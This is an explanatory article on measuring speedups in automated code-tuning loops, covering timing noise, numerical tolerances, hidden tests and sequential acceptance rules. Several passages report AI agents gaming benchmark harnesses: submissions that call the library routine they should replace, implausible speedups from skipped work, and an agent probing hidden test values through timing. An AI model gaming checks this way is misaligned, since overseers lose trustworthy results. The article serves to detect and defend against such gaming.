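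*RealisticTritonBench* times the whole application. It puts the kernel into a working language model server, and a separate program measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response. Work that a kernel postpones still delays the response. Old or unfinished results make the model's answers worse, and an accuracy test then detects the problem. But a small gain in one kernel may be hard to detect among everything else the server does, so this kind of test is better for confirming an improvement than for running a hundred quick trials.

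For the final grade, Budanaz and colleagues ran each version five times on each of four inputs and compared median times. They credited a difference only if it was statistically significant in a rank test, which uses the order of the run times rather than their averages. Otherwise they recorded no change, as they did for 215 of 8,764 correct timed inputs. Without this step, an ordinary fluctuation could have counted as a speedup.

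Their harness also looks for results that the hardware could not have produced. Any program that reads and writes a certain amount of data needs at least the time it takes to move that data:

minimum time = bytes the task must move ÷ peak memory speed

The test machine could move 5.3 terabytes a second, so moving one gigabyte takes at least about 0.19 milliseconds. The harness flags any result faster than half that minimum, or about 0.09 milliseconds. It also flags speedups above 2,000-fold on the CPU or 16,000-fold on the GPU. The 5,309-fold speedup on the sum would have exceeded the CPU limit. The 374-fold speedup on ReLU would not, but on a large array it would probably have failed the memory-speed check, because returning an array without reading it takes almost no time. Neither check can catch a false gain of 30%, which is small enough to be plausible.

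A separate check scans the source code for operations that a calculation shouldn't need, such as pausing, reading a clock, opening files or loading more code while it runs. Together these checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions, about one in 200, and a person inspected each one. Because so few need inspection, and clearing an honest one takes only a few minutes, the automatic checks can flag doubtful cases.

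Other harnesses check whether the submitted code did the work at all. *CANN Bench* (2026) awards credit for speed only if it can attribute the measured time to the candidate's own kernel. *KernelGenBench* (2026) intercepted 13 shortcut submissions when models had one attempt at each task and 30 when they had five. Some of them called the existing library routine they were supposed to replace. A benchmark of kernel writing has to reject such calls, but a team that only wants faster software may be glad to find a better library, so the check should depend on the team's goal.

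Language models can help screen candidates, but they are too inaccurate to replace testing. Lange and colleagues tuned models for robust-kbench that correctly classified about 82% of kernels for compilation errors and only 73% for numerical errors. They used these models to discard weak proposals, then made the final decision by testing the rest on real hardware. In the simpler half of the tasks, this screening raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%.

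### How close is close enough

For many programs, the output check can require an exact match. Smith's file compressor, for example, had to reproduce every byte. Numerical code can rarely be checked this way because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Many of the best optimizations change the order by splitting a long sum into parts and adding them in parallel.

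A harness therefore accepts an answer within some tolerance. The usual rule applies to each number in the output:

|candidate − reference| ≤ absolute tolerance + relative tolerance × |reference|

If the tolerance is too strict, the loop rejects sound optimizations and may never find the fast parallel version, but if it's too loose, wrong answers pass. For example, the outputs of softmax over 10,000 numbers average 0.0001, so with an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a program that returned only zeros could pass. Lange and colleagues dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01 for a similar reason.

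Published harnesses allow different amounts of error in a kernel's output, so the same output could pass one harness and fail another. Lange and colleagues allowed an error of 0.00001 in robust-kbench. *AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), which applies Karpathy's loop to kernels, allows 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers, and Zhang and colleagues allow 0.001.

Budanaz and colleagues make the tolerance depend on the calculation. Rounding errors point in both directions and partly cancel, so in a sum of ℓ terms the total error tends to grow with √ℓ rather than with ℓ. They raise the absolute tolerance to at least

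ε × √ℓ × largest value in the reference output

where ε is the smallest relative step the number format can represent, about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers. For a sum of a million terms, this allows an error of about 0.00012 times the largest output. At roughly 70 million terms, rounding alone could use up the whole relative tolerance of 0.001. The harness then declares the case impossible to grade instead of marking the candidate wrong.

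A second rule limits the error of the output as a whole, since many small errors could each pass and still add up. To test their tolerances, Budanaz and colleagues damaged correct outputs in 17 ways. On the scientific kernels, adding the second rule reduced the share of damaged outputs that the harness accepted from up to 7.0% to at most 3.2%. Correct versions that the compiler had heavily optimized used no more than 3.8% of the error this rule allowed, so the rule could probably be tighter. Because a few percent of the damaged outputs still passed, a kept change that only just meets the tolerance is worth inspecting.

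The same problem arises when a harness checks whether code gives consistent results. Jaber and Jaber run each kernel three times on the same input and require bit-for-bit identical output. This catches parallel threads that interfere with each other, but it also rejects correct code that adds numbers in whatever order the threads finish. Budanaz and colleagues allow a small difference between runs. The strict check suits a team that needs reproducible results, and it's easier to implement.

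A tolerance also determines whether a candidate can gain speed by giving up accuracy. If it can, the baseline should be allowed to do the same. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster in a mode called TF32, which keeps fewer digits. KernelBench allowed candidates to use TF32 but timed them against PyTorch with it switched off. When Zhang and colleagues switched it on for PyTorch too, GPT-5.5's average speedup on tasks that chain several operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88, which is slower than PyTorch. The hidden inputs lowered it only to 0.85, so on these tasks the unfair baseline had inflated the result far more than the shortcuts had.

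Checking takes time. In *AutoKernel*, a candidate must pass five groups of tests, covering different sizes, number formats and awkward inputs, before the harness measures its speed. These tests take about 30 seconds of each 90-second cycle. Running the quickest test first saves some of that time, since it rejects badly broken candidates in under a second.

### What secrecy costs

An agent needs some feedback to improve its code, but everything the harness reports about a hidden test also reveals something about that test. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, the agent gets back a single speedup figure and never sees the program's output. One agent still tried to infer the hidden values from the reported speedup by submitting code whose running time depended on them. The attempt gained nothing because the final grade used a different seed, and the agent's final answer was about as fast as the baseline.

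The safest harness would report nothing at all until the end. Budanaz and colleagues tried this by giving some agents no scores and a single submission:

| Kernels | Compared with agents that had | Speed without scores | 95% interval | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | scores and unlimited submissions | 0.88× | 0.81–0.97 | 1.69 times lower |
| Loops | scores and one submission | 0.86× | 0.78–0.95 | 1.42 times lower |
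| Scientific code | scores and one submission | 0.81× | 0.69–0.94 | 1.78 times lower |

A program running at 0.81 times the speed takes about 23% longer. Agents without scores also spent less, presumably because they stopped sooner. The experiments covered three openly available models, so the size of the effect could differ for stronger ones.

Allowing more than one submission for the final grade made no measurable difference to speed, so the paper recommends unlimited scoring during the work and a single graded submission at the end. A tuning loop can follow the same pattern by scoring every candidate on one set of inputs and reserving another set for the version it finally proposes to keep.

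An agent that sees only a score can't tell why its code failed. Lange and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, summaries of error messages helped models produce working kernels more reliably than repeated independent attempts did. A harness can provide such details without drawing on the hidden tests by showing the agent every error and output on a few public inputs, and only a pass or fail and a score on the rest. *HPCAgent-Bench* has a similar optional setting that shows compiler messages and the spread of the timings but nothing computed from the hidden inputs.

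## Measuring the baseline and its noise

Even with a harness that no agent can fool, nobody can say whether the last 0.1-second gain in the 20-second build was real without knowing how much the build time varies by itself. It's best to find out before the tuning starts:

1. Close other programs and fix whatever can be fixed, such as the processor's clock speed, the cores the program may use and the versions of its libraries.
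2. Run the code a few times and discard those timings, so that caches fill up and any compilation during the run finishes.
3. Run the unchanged code 20 or 30 times, each time in a new process, and calculate the standard deviation, which measures how widely the times scatter around their average.
4. Compare the unchanged code with itself, using the harness exactly as the loop will use it. Engineers call this an A/A test.
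5. Work out how many runs it takes to detect the smallest gain worth having.

Autoresearch measures its baseline by running the unchanged script once. The developer Dean Sharon ran it for a week and got six "improvements" from 700 experiments, with no confidence in any of them. Sharon explains in *How I Built Eval Tools for Karpathy's Autoresearch* that a single baseline run was too noisy to estimate the noise from, so the resulting tool uses the last five experiments. But those experiments test five different changes, so their spread mixes noise with real effects. Repeating the unchanged code avoids this, though five repeats are still too few. If run times follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five runs. With 30 runs, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.3 times.

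### Why identical runs differ

*Pitfalls of benchmarking on modern systems* (Marr, 2026) illustrates the problem with an invented Java program that produces payslips. The first run speeds up over four iterations and then levels off. A second run with the same setup levels off at a faster speed, and a third at a slower one. The third run changes speed again at iteration 15, long after it seemed stable. Several causes could explain each difference, and the timings alone aren't enough to identify the right one.

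| Source | What differs between runs | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | The processor slows down when hot or on battery power | Fix the frequency |
| Core type | The operating system moves the program between fast and slow cores | Tie it to chosen cores |
| Caches | Data from an earlier run is still in fast memory | Start every run from the same state |
| Compilation during the run | The compiler sees slightly different behavior and optimizes differently | Discard the warm-up, use several processes |
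| Memory layout | Code and data sit at different addresses | Measure under many layouts |
| Shared machines | Other customers' programs compete for the hardware | Run both versions at the same time |
| Random seeds | A model starts from different weights or sees its data in another order | Repeat with several seeds |
| Parallel arithmetic on a GPU | Threads finish in a different order, so sums round differently | Use deterministic routines, which are often slower |

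Warm-up time depends on the language. In *Duet Benchmarking*, Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020) discarded the first half of the iterations for programs on the Java virtual machine and none for programs compiled in advance. Performance can still change after a long warm-up. Marr describes a mechanism in the Java virtual machine that frees some internal classes after one second per megabyte of maximum heap size, which is more than an hour into the run with a 4-gigabyte heap.

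Shared machines can be far noisier than dedicated ones. Bulej and colleagues timed one Java benchmark on an idle server of their own and on a rented cloud machine. The gap between the fastest and slowest results was about 16% of the mean on the server and about 150% in the cloud.

Training scripts have noise in both speed and model quality. Under autoresearch's fixed time budget, a run that happens to go slower tends to end with a worse score. Tiny rounding differences can also grow over thousands of steps. Fixing the random seed makes runs more repeatable, but the comparison then covers only one set of starting weights, and another set might favor the old version.

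### Comparing the code with itself

An A/A test runs the same code as both the baseline and the candidate, so any difference the harness reports is an error. Over 20 repeated comparisons, the errors should average close to zero, and their spread shows how far apart two equally fast versions can appear. Greedy acceptance would keep about half of these identical candidates. If the candidate keeps measuring faster, the harness is biased toward whichever version runs second.

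Bulej and colleagues compared two measurement methods using A/A tests, in which both sides run the same program. The true ratio of the run times was therefore exactly 1, and the method with the narrower confidence interval around that ratio was more accurate.

The standard deviation of individual runs can understate the noise of a comparison. If each process settles at its own speed, as in Marr's example, a hundred timings inside one process will agree closely with each other and still differ from those in the next process by several percent. The sample size is then the number of processes. Bulej and colleagues say that testing one pair of Java versions on one benchmark realistically takes 30 ten-minute runs of each version, or ten machine hours in total.

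The same test can show how much the agent's results vary. Budanaz and colleagues gave one model the same string-search kernel 20 times under identical settings, and its final speedups ranged from 0.5× to almost 100×. On some other kernels, the results hardly varied. A better result after one night with new agent instructions is therefore very weak evidence that the instructions helped.

### Bias that more runs don't remove

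Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, tested whether a compiler's -O3 setting, which optimizes more aggressively, produces faster programs than -O2. They built a Perl interpreter 33 times, changing only the order in which the build joined the compiled files. The -O3 version ran at 0.92 to 1.10 times the speed of the -O2 version, depending on that order. Five runs in each setup agreed closely, so a careful engineer who tested only one order could have reported either a slowdown or a speedup with a tight confidence interval.

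The amount of text in the shell's environment variables also affected measured speed, even when the program never used the text. For one program in the study, changing the amount moved the speed of -O3 relative to -O2 from 0.88 to 1.09. On a tiny test program, adding unused text often changed the run time by about 33% and once by almost 300%.

Both effects come from memory layout. Environment variables sit in memory next to the program's working data, so a longer variable pushes that data to new addresses. Caches and other parts of the processor work better with some addresses than others. Curtsinger and Berger (2013), in *STABILIZER*, point out that a compiled program samples only one of the possible layouts, however many times it runs. They found that link order, the order of the compiled files, could by itself slow a program by up to 57%.

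Layout effects are worse than ordinary noise for a tuning loop, because every edit can move all the code after it. A candidate may win because its layout happens to be fast, and more runs of the same build will confirm the win. The next edit may then lose that advantage, making a good idea look like a slowdown. A plain A/A test can't detect the problem, since both sides have the same layout. It helps to build the unchanged source several times with different link orders and compare the builds.

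Mytkowicz and colleagues suggest measuring under many setups. They ran the Perl interpreter three times in each of the 484 combinations of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, and found that -O3 gave a speedup of 1.007 ± 0.003. Few tuning loops have time for thousands of runs to find a gain of 0.7%, but a build script can easily shuffle the link order and pad an environment variable before each of 20 runs.

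Curtsinger and Berger's tool Stabilizer moves a running program's functions and data to new random addresses every half second, so a single run averages over many layouts. It slows programs by a median of 6.7%. Using it, they found that -O3 differed significantly from -O2 in speed on 9 of 18 programs, and was slower on three of those. Across all 18, they could not distinguish the effect from noise. The flag may still help on average, but any benefit was too small or too uneven to detect.

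The original tool is no longer practical for most teams. Rosbach's *Stabilizer* calls it "long-unmaintained" and offers a version for a newer compiler that still sometimes crashes when it moves code. The measurements are also old, and the effect may be larger or smaller on current processors. Still, Marr's 2026 list of pitfalls includes linking order.

This complicates the advice to fix the environment. It seems better to fix clock speed and background programs, which have little to do with the edit, and to let the memory layout vary. Address randomization, a security feature, places a program at a new location in memory each time it starts. Marr mentions turning it off as one way to get steadier timings, and Mytkowicz and colleagues turned it off so that they could repeat their experiments. The timings then scatter less, but they all come from one layout.

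*ElastiBench* (2024) reports that a measured change of 3% to 10% on shared cloud machines may not be real even when it is statistically significant. A significance test accounts only for variation within each version's runs, so it can't rule out a difference caused by another workload on the machine that was busy throughout one version's runs and idle during the other's.

### Mean, median, minimum or instruction count

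Suppose five runs take 99, 100, 100, 101 and 130 seconds, and the last is slow because a backup started. The mean is 106 seconds, the median is 100 and the minimum is 99.

People who prefer the minimum argue that interference can only add time, so the fastest run is closest to the time the code itself needs. The minimum works well for short calculations on a quiet machine. It fails if the processor briefly ran at a higher clock speed, and it favors whichever version had more runs, since extra runs can only lower a minimum. It also ignores slowdowns caused by the program itself. If a candidate creates so much garbage in memory that every fourth run pauses for ten seconds, neither the minimum nor the median will change.

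The mean does include those pauses, and it's the right number for someone who pays for total machine time. But one backup can distort it. A sensible default is to compare the medians and check the mean too. If the two disagree about which version is faster, the slow runs need explaining before anyone accepts the change.

Instruction counts avoid most timing noise. A tool such as Valgrind counts the instructions a program executes, and for a deterministic program the count is nearly the same every time, even on a busy cloud machine. It can therefore reveal a 0.1% change that timing noise would hide. But the count is only a proxy for speed. In the tiny test program whose run time changed by 33%, the code was identical, so an instruction count would have shown almost no difference. The count also excludes time spent waiting for memory, and it can rise when a program splits its work across eight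 cores, even though the program finishes sooner. Instruction counts are useful for screening changes that remove work, but a timed run should confirm the gain.

### Running the two versions alternately

The simplest schedule runs the baseline several times and then the candidate several times. Any drift in the machine's speed then shows up as a difference between the two versions. Suppose a laptop heats up so that each run takes 0.5 seconds longer than the one before, and the candidate is truly 2 seconds faster. With five baseline runs followed by five candidate runs, the drift adds 2.5 seconds to the candidate's average relative to the baseline's, so the candidate looks 0.5 seconds slower. Alternating the versions cuts the bias to 0.5 seconds, and also swapping the order in every second pair cuts it to 0.1 seconds.

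A tuning loop is especially vulnerable to drift if it measures the incumbent once in the evening and compares every candidate with that stored measurement until morning.

Runs can affect each other even without drift. Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, first noticed this on servers with an uneven memory arrangement, where running a large processor benchmark beforehand tripled the result of a memory benchmark. They then collected nearly 2.3 million measurements from over 1,700 servers, running the same tests in both fixed and random order. The order could bias results by 50% or more, and in 72% of cases it could have changed a conclusion. These were low-level tests of processors and memory, which are probably more sensitive to order than a typical application. The researchers also examined the published code behind 56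 systems papers and found none that clearly randomized the order.

Strict alternation has the same weakness, since the candidate always runs after the baseline and may benefit from a cache the baseline warmed. Choosing the order within each pair by coin flip fixes this. If runs leave a lot of state behind, each run also needs a clean start.

On a shared machine, the two versions can run at the same time. Bulej and colleagues gave each version one of two virtual cores and started every measured operation simultaneously, so that interference from other workloads on the machine would slow both. They then analyzed the ratio of each pair of times. Compared with ordinary random interleaving, this made the confidence intervals about 5 times narrower for a set of Java and Scala programs and 37 times narrower for a set of compiled ones. Nearly all of the improvement disappeared when they shuffled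 the data to pair each timing with one from another moment, which shows that the benefit came from sharing the same interference. The method doesn't suit a program that needs every core or the whole GPU, and a candidate that uses a lot of memory bandwidth may slow down the baseline.

### How many runs a small gain needs

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and a candidate is truly 2 seconds faster. With five separate runs of each version, the standard error of the difference, meaning the typical error in the measured gain, is

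√(3²/5 + 3²/5) = 1.9 seconds

The error is about as large as the gain, so the faster candidate would look slower in roughly one comparison in seven. Just as often, a candidate with no gain would look at least 2 seconds faster.

The number of runs needed depends on two choices. Here the test should wrongly report a gain for at most 5% of candidates that have none, and it should detect a true 2-second gain 80% of the time. Statisticians call the second figure power. Under the normal approximation these choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842, and the formula is

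runs of each version = 2 × 3² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 2² ≈ 28

That makes 56 runs, or a little over an hour and a half for one candidate.

Alternated pairs need fewer runs if the two times in a pair tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference within one pair is

√(2 × 3² × (1 − 0.8)) = 1.9 seconds

and the number of pairs is 1.9² × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ 2² ≈ 6. Those 12 runs take 20 minutes.

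| True gain | Separate runs of each version | Alternated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 13 | 3 |
| 2 s | 28 | 6 |
| 1 s | 112 | 23 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low because the normal approximation treats the standard deviation as known. Estimating it from so few pairs raises the 6 to 7 or 8.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption that each team should check with an A/A test of alternated pairs. The correlation may well be that high if the noise comes from slow changes, such as heat or other workloads on the same machine. But if the noise comes from the random memory layout each process gets when it starts, the correlation will be near zero and pairing won't help.

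### Thirty runs for code labelled fast

Many published comparisons use far fewer runs than they need by this arithmetic. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) re-timed 1,538 Python tasks from four benchmarks that test whether language models write efficient code. Each task comes with an ordinary solution and one that the benchmark presents as faster. Two of the benchmarks had timed each solution once, and the others five or six times. Le and colleagues ran both solutions 30 times on a quiet machine, using the benchmarks' own test inputs, and compared the times with a rank test. Only 94 of the "fast" solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster.

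Budanaz and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that reported speedups are often unreliable, but it doesn't show that noise produced the other 94%. Le and colleagues counted a solution as not significantly faster if it failed the tests or ran out of time. They also inspected 308 of the tasks without a significant gain. In 99 of them, the "fast" version contained no meaningful improvement. In 15 of those it was identical to the original, and in another it only reordered some conditions. The remaining 209 had a better algorithm or data structure, but the inputs were usually too small for it to matter. In one task, the longest list had six items, so replacing a cubic-time method with a quadratic one saved almost nothing.

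About a quarter of 1,345 previously undetected improvements became significant when measured with tests designed to make slow code run longer. More repeats can't reveal a gain in code that the workload barely exercises, so a tuning loop that finds no improvements may need larger inputs before it needs more runs.

In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) still compare seven combinations of models and agent software on one run each, and they warn that the results are not statistically stable rankings. Many of the speedups are around tenfold, too large to be explained by timing noise of a few percent, but variation between an agent's runs could change the ranking.

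### Cheap screening first

A full test takes 20 minutes, which is too long to spend on every idea when most of them don't help. Suppose the agent proposes 100 changes to the 100-second program. Eighty make it at least 5 seconds slower, ten make no difference and ten save 2 seconds. Testing each change with six alternated pairs takes 33 hours. The harness can instead run one pair per change and continue only if the candidate was faster. This removes nearly all of the slow changes, half of the neutral ones and about 15% of the good ones. Measuring the remaining changes with six new pairs each brings the total to about 10 hours.

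The second stage needs fresh runs because some candidates pass the first by luck. The acceptance rule then determines whether the remaining difference is big enough to keep the candidate, and its threshold can be based on the noise estimate.

Budanaz and colleagues measured performance in two stages. While an agent worked, it received a score based on the fastest of five runs on one input. The final grade took more measuring. Bulej and colleagues suggest using cheap cloud machines to check many versions and sending the suspicious ones to dedicated hardware.

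It's tempting to keep adding runs until a result becomes significant, but this breaks an ordinary test. Someone who applies a test with a 5% error rate at five evenly spaced points during a measurement, and stops at the first significant result, will report a difference between identical programs about 14% of the time. Koch, Heisterberg and colleagues (2026), in *AdapBench*, use a method that allows checking after every measurement. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the performance change is no larger than a chosen limit *m*, here 3%. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1, and each new paired difference *X* updates it:

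new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(*X* − *m*))

The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier measurements. If the true change is exactly *m*, the bets are fair and wealth doesn't grow on average. The chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. Stopping when it reaches 20 therefore keeps the error rate to at most 5%. Koch and colleagues require 40 because they watch for slowdowns as well as speedups.

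In one case, a 7.9% change needed only 108 of the 1,490 planned measurements. A 3.2% change was so close to the limit that the method could not stop early. On eight Java projects, stopping early and measuring the most promising benchmarks first took 42% less measuring time than the best equally accurate fixed schedule. On four Go projects, this combination saved 85% of a full run and still found every change. A tuning loop that looks for 1% gains would need a lower limit and would probably save less, since small differences take longest to settle.

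## Deciding whether to keep one change

Greedy acceptance keeps any candidate that the harness times as faster than the current version. If the harness times each version once under the same conditions, this rule keeps about half of all changes that make no difference, because either version is equally likely to come out faster.

A tuner that compares single runs will also often keep harmful changes. The run times of the earlier 100-second program have a standard deviation of 3 seconds, so a change that makes it 1 second slower will still measure faster in about 41% of single-run comparisons.

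Many loops save a run by comparing each candidate with a stored time for the incumbent. Any error in that measurement affects every decision until a new version replaces the incumbent. If the stored time is 103 seconds because the first run started with a cold cache, a change with no effect passes 84% of the time. If the stored time is a lucky 97 seconds, a candidate that is truly 2 seconds faster passes only 37% of the time, compared with 68% when the loop times both versions again.

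### A noise band and a second run

A cheap improvement is to repeat the measurement only when the gain is small enough to be noise. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, describe a team of AI agents that uses this rule, including when it tunes Karpathy's training script. They call the harm from a false acceptance "champion pollution", because every later candidate builds on the wrong version and has to beat its score. In their rule, σ is the standard deviation between single runs of the same code:

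| Measured gain | Decision |
|---|---|
| More than 2σ | keep |
| Between 0 and 2σ | run the candidate again with another random seed, and keep it if both runs beat the incumbent |
| Zero or less | reject |

Once the system has three pairs of runs, it estimates σ from the reruns. In a separate check on Karpathy's task, Gao and colleagues found a σ of about 0.0007 bits per byte, so the band ends at about 0.0015. In one run, a wider model improved the score by 0.0048, far outside the band. A gain of 0.001, Karpathy's example of a small improvement, would need a second run.

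Two standard deviations may sound like the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it's a weaker standard here. The σ describes one run, while the gain is the difference between two runs, and both of them vary. The standard error of the difference is

√(σ² + σ²) = 1.41σ

so a gain of 2σ is only 2 ÷ 1.41 = 1.41 standard errors. A change with no effect exceeds that 7.9% of the time. Lowering this to 5% would take a band of 2.33σ.

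Many more no-effect changes pass because of the second run. Suppose the incumbent's score comes from a single run, and both of the candidate's runs have to beat it. If the incumbent's run was unlucky, beating it twice is easy. Another 27% of no-effect changes pass this way, for a total of about 34%. That is better than 50%, but still high for a rule that appears to require strong evidence. The rate may be lower in practice, because an incumbent usually won its place with a good score. However, a lucky stored score also makes the loop reject more real gains.

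If the loop runs both versions twice and keeps the candidate only when the average gain exceeds 1.65σ, it accepts changes with no effect 5% of the time. It can still reject a candidate that does worse in the first pair of runs, which saves half the runs on most bad ideas. This early rejection also discards some good ideas, because a real gain of 1σ looks like no gain or a loss in 24% of first comparisons.

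In one series of 93 experiments, AutoScientists accepted seven improvements. Gao and colleagues list one of them as a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting version, which presumably means that the agents measured it again and got a better number.

### A fixed number of runs

A more reliable approach is to choose the number of runs in advance, complete them all and apply a standard test. Suppose someone runs the 100-second program and a candidate in six alternated pairs. The candidate saves 4.4, −0.6, 3.1, 0.2, 3.5 and 1.4 seconds, an average of 2.0. Three common tests give different answers:

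| Test | What it uses | Chance of a result this good from a no-effect change | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | average gain and its spread | 2.8% | keep |
| Signed-rank test | which gains and losses are largest | 4.7% | keep |
| Sign test | how many pairs the candidate won | 10.9% | reject |

The t-test extracts the most information from clean data, but one run that coincides with a backup can distort it. The signed-rank test limits that distortion because it ranks the differences by size instead of using their exact values. The sign test discards the most information but suits results recorded only as wins and losses.

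Tests based on ranks or signs also need a minimum number of runs. With four pairs of runs, a candidate can't pass at the 5% level even if it wins all four, because a change with no effect would do that one time in 16. Five wins out of five is enough, because that happens by chance only one time in 32. If the runs are not paired, an ordinary rank test needs at least three runs of each version. With three of each, the candidate passes only if its slowest run is faster than the incumbent's fastest, which happens by chance one time in 20.

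A significant result means the gain is probably above zero, but the gain may still be too small to justify the extra code. OpenAI's Parameter Golf, a contest to train a language model in under ten minutes on eight GPUs, therefore requires a new record to improve the loss by at least 0.005 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) and show a significant result at the 1% level, according to *record submissions*. A tuning loop can combine both requirements by subtracting the smallest worthwhile gain from every difference before testing. If that minimum is 0.5 seconds, the candidate above fails the t-test. Its average gain of 2.0 seconds is good evidence of some improvement, but six pairs are too few to show an improvement of more than 0.5 seconds.

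The main drawback of using a fixed number of pairs is wasted runs. A candidate that is 10 seconds slower in each of the first two pairs will still be run in the other four.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

Chess programmers have long had trouble telling whether a change helps, because most changes to a strong engine alter its results by a fraction of a percent. Stockfish's developers test changes to their engine, one of the strongest, on Fishtest, a platform that spreads the test games over many volunteers' computers. Fishtest uses a form of the sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the change.

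The test compares two hypotheses, for example that a change adds nothing and that it adds 2 points on a rating scale. After each batch of games it asks how much likelier the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, code from the Go program Leela Zero, has the basic calculation:

LLR = wins × ln(*p*₁(win) ÷ *p*₀(win)) + draws × ln(*p*₁(draw) ÷ *p*₀(draw)) + losses × ln(*p*₁(loss) ÷ *p*₀(loss))

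LLR stands for log-likelihood ratio. Here *p*₀ is the probability of a result if the change adds nothing, and *p*₁ is its probability if the change adds the 2 points. The test stops at one of two bounds:

- It accepts the change when LLR reaches ln((1 − β) ÷ α).
- It rejects the change when LLR falls to ln(β ÷ (1 − α)).

α is the accepted risk of keeping a useless change and β the accepted risk of rejecting one that adds the full 2 points. Fishtest sets both to 5%, as a post in *SPRT questions* explains, which puts the bounds at +2.94 and −2.94. At the upper bound, the results are 19 times likelier if the change helps.

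Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) reproduces the record of a change that passed two such tests in May 2026. The first test compared a gain of 0 Elo points with a gain of 2. The new version won 20,207 games, lost 19,894 and drew 38,071, a score of 50.2%, and the test stopped at a log-likelihood ratio of 2.95. The second test compared gains of 0.5 and 2.5 points and took another 44,360 games.

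In Fishtest, engines play every opening twice, swapping sides, so an opening that favors White helps each engine once. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, counting the results of these pairs instead of single games saves a lot of testing. In the May record, the variance was only about 35% of what independent games with the same wins, draws and losses would have produced, so the test needed roughly a third as many games. Alternating two versions of a program also reduces the testing needed, because conditions that affect both versions similarly tend to cancel out.

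The expected length of a test depends on the gap between the two hypotheses. In the forum thread *SPRT and narrowing of (elo1 - elo0) difference*, a programmer named Michel shows that halving the gap quadruples the number of games, as it does in a fixed-size test. The average is highest when the true gain is halfway between the hypotheses, reaching 28,335 games in the thread's example with a gap of 6 Elo points. A single test can run much longer. *SPRT questions* describes one that was still undecided after 233,707 games, with a test statistic of only 0.72. An unattended loop therefore needs a maximum number of runs, after which it rejects the candidate.

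The same method works for run times. Suppose the gain varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 1.9 seconds, and the two hypotheses are no gain and a gain of 2 seconds. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a pair with a measured gain of *X* seconds adds

2 × (*X* − 1) ÷ 1.9²

to the total. A gain of more than 1 second counts for the candidate and anything less counts against it. The six pairs from the previous example bring the total to 1.9, 1.0, 2.2, 1.7 and then 3.1, so the loop could have kept the candidate after five pairs. When the gain really is 2 seconds, the test takes about six pairs on average. A fixed-size test with the same error rates takes ten.

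The formula depends on a good estimate of the noise. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, each pair counts for four times what it should, and the test will stop too early. One interrupted run can also push the total over a bound.

Chess programmers test different hypotheses when a change isn't meant to improve play. The guide *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* recommends comparing a loss of 5 points with no loss for code cleanups in a strong engine. A tuning loop could do the same for the simplifications that Karpathy's instructions tell the agent to keep even without a gain. It might compare the hypothesis that the simpler version is 1% slower with the hypothesis that it is equally fast.

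If a change only makes a chess engine faster, playing games is an indirect way to measure it. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* says that a script that times the engine directly may need fewer resources. When games are used, the test's settings should match the expected gain. In *sprt and margin of error*, the programmer Gary Linscott writes that Fishtest's settings are meant for small improvements, and that someone expecting gains of 60 or 70 points would probably choose different ones.

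### Betting on wins and losses

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a simpler sequential rule for agents that edit their own prompts. The incumbent prompt and the edited candidate answer the same questions. The candidate wins a question if only it is right, and loses if only the incumbent is right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't count. If the candidate is no better, it should win at most half of the questions that count.

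PACE then bets against that claim, much as *AdapBench* does with timings. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half of its current wealth on each question that counts, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. PACE keeps the candidate once the wealth reaches 20, which limits the risk of a false acceptance to 5%. If the questions run out first, it rejects the candidate.

Seven straight wins bring the wealth to 17.1 and an eighth to 25.6, so eight in a row are enough. A loss halves the wealth, and each further win recovers only part of that:

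| Losses | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 13 |

Betting half the wealth works well for large improvements but poorly for small ones, because wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the questions that count. A candidate that wins 60% is better than the incumbent, but its wealth tends to shrink, so PACE will probably reject it even with unlimited questions. If PACE bet a fifth of the wealth instead, it would accept this candidate after roughly 150 questions that count.

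ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen2.5 language models solving grade-school math problems. The loop used 40 problems to decide whether to keep each edit, and 120 others were used only to check those decisions. ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction in the prompt so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. Another model suggested one edit per round. Over five runs with each of two models, greedy acceptance kept 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run. Of these, 30 to 42% were false acceptances according to the 120 extra problems, and 10 to 33% lowered accuracy. PACE kept only the removal of the harmful instruction in each run, and needed about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

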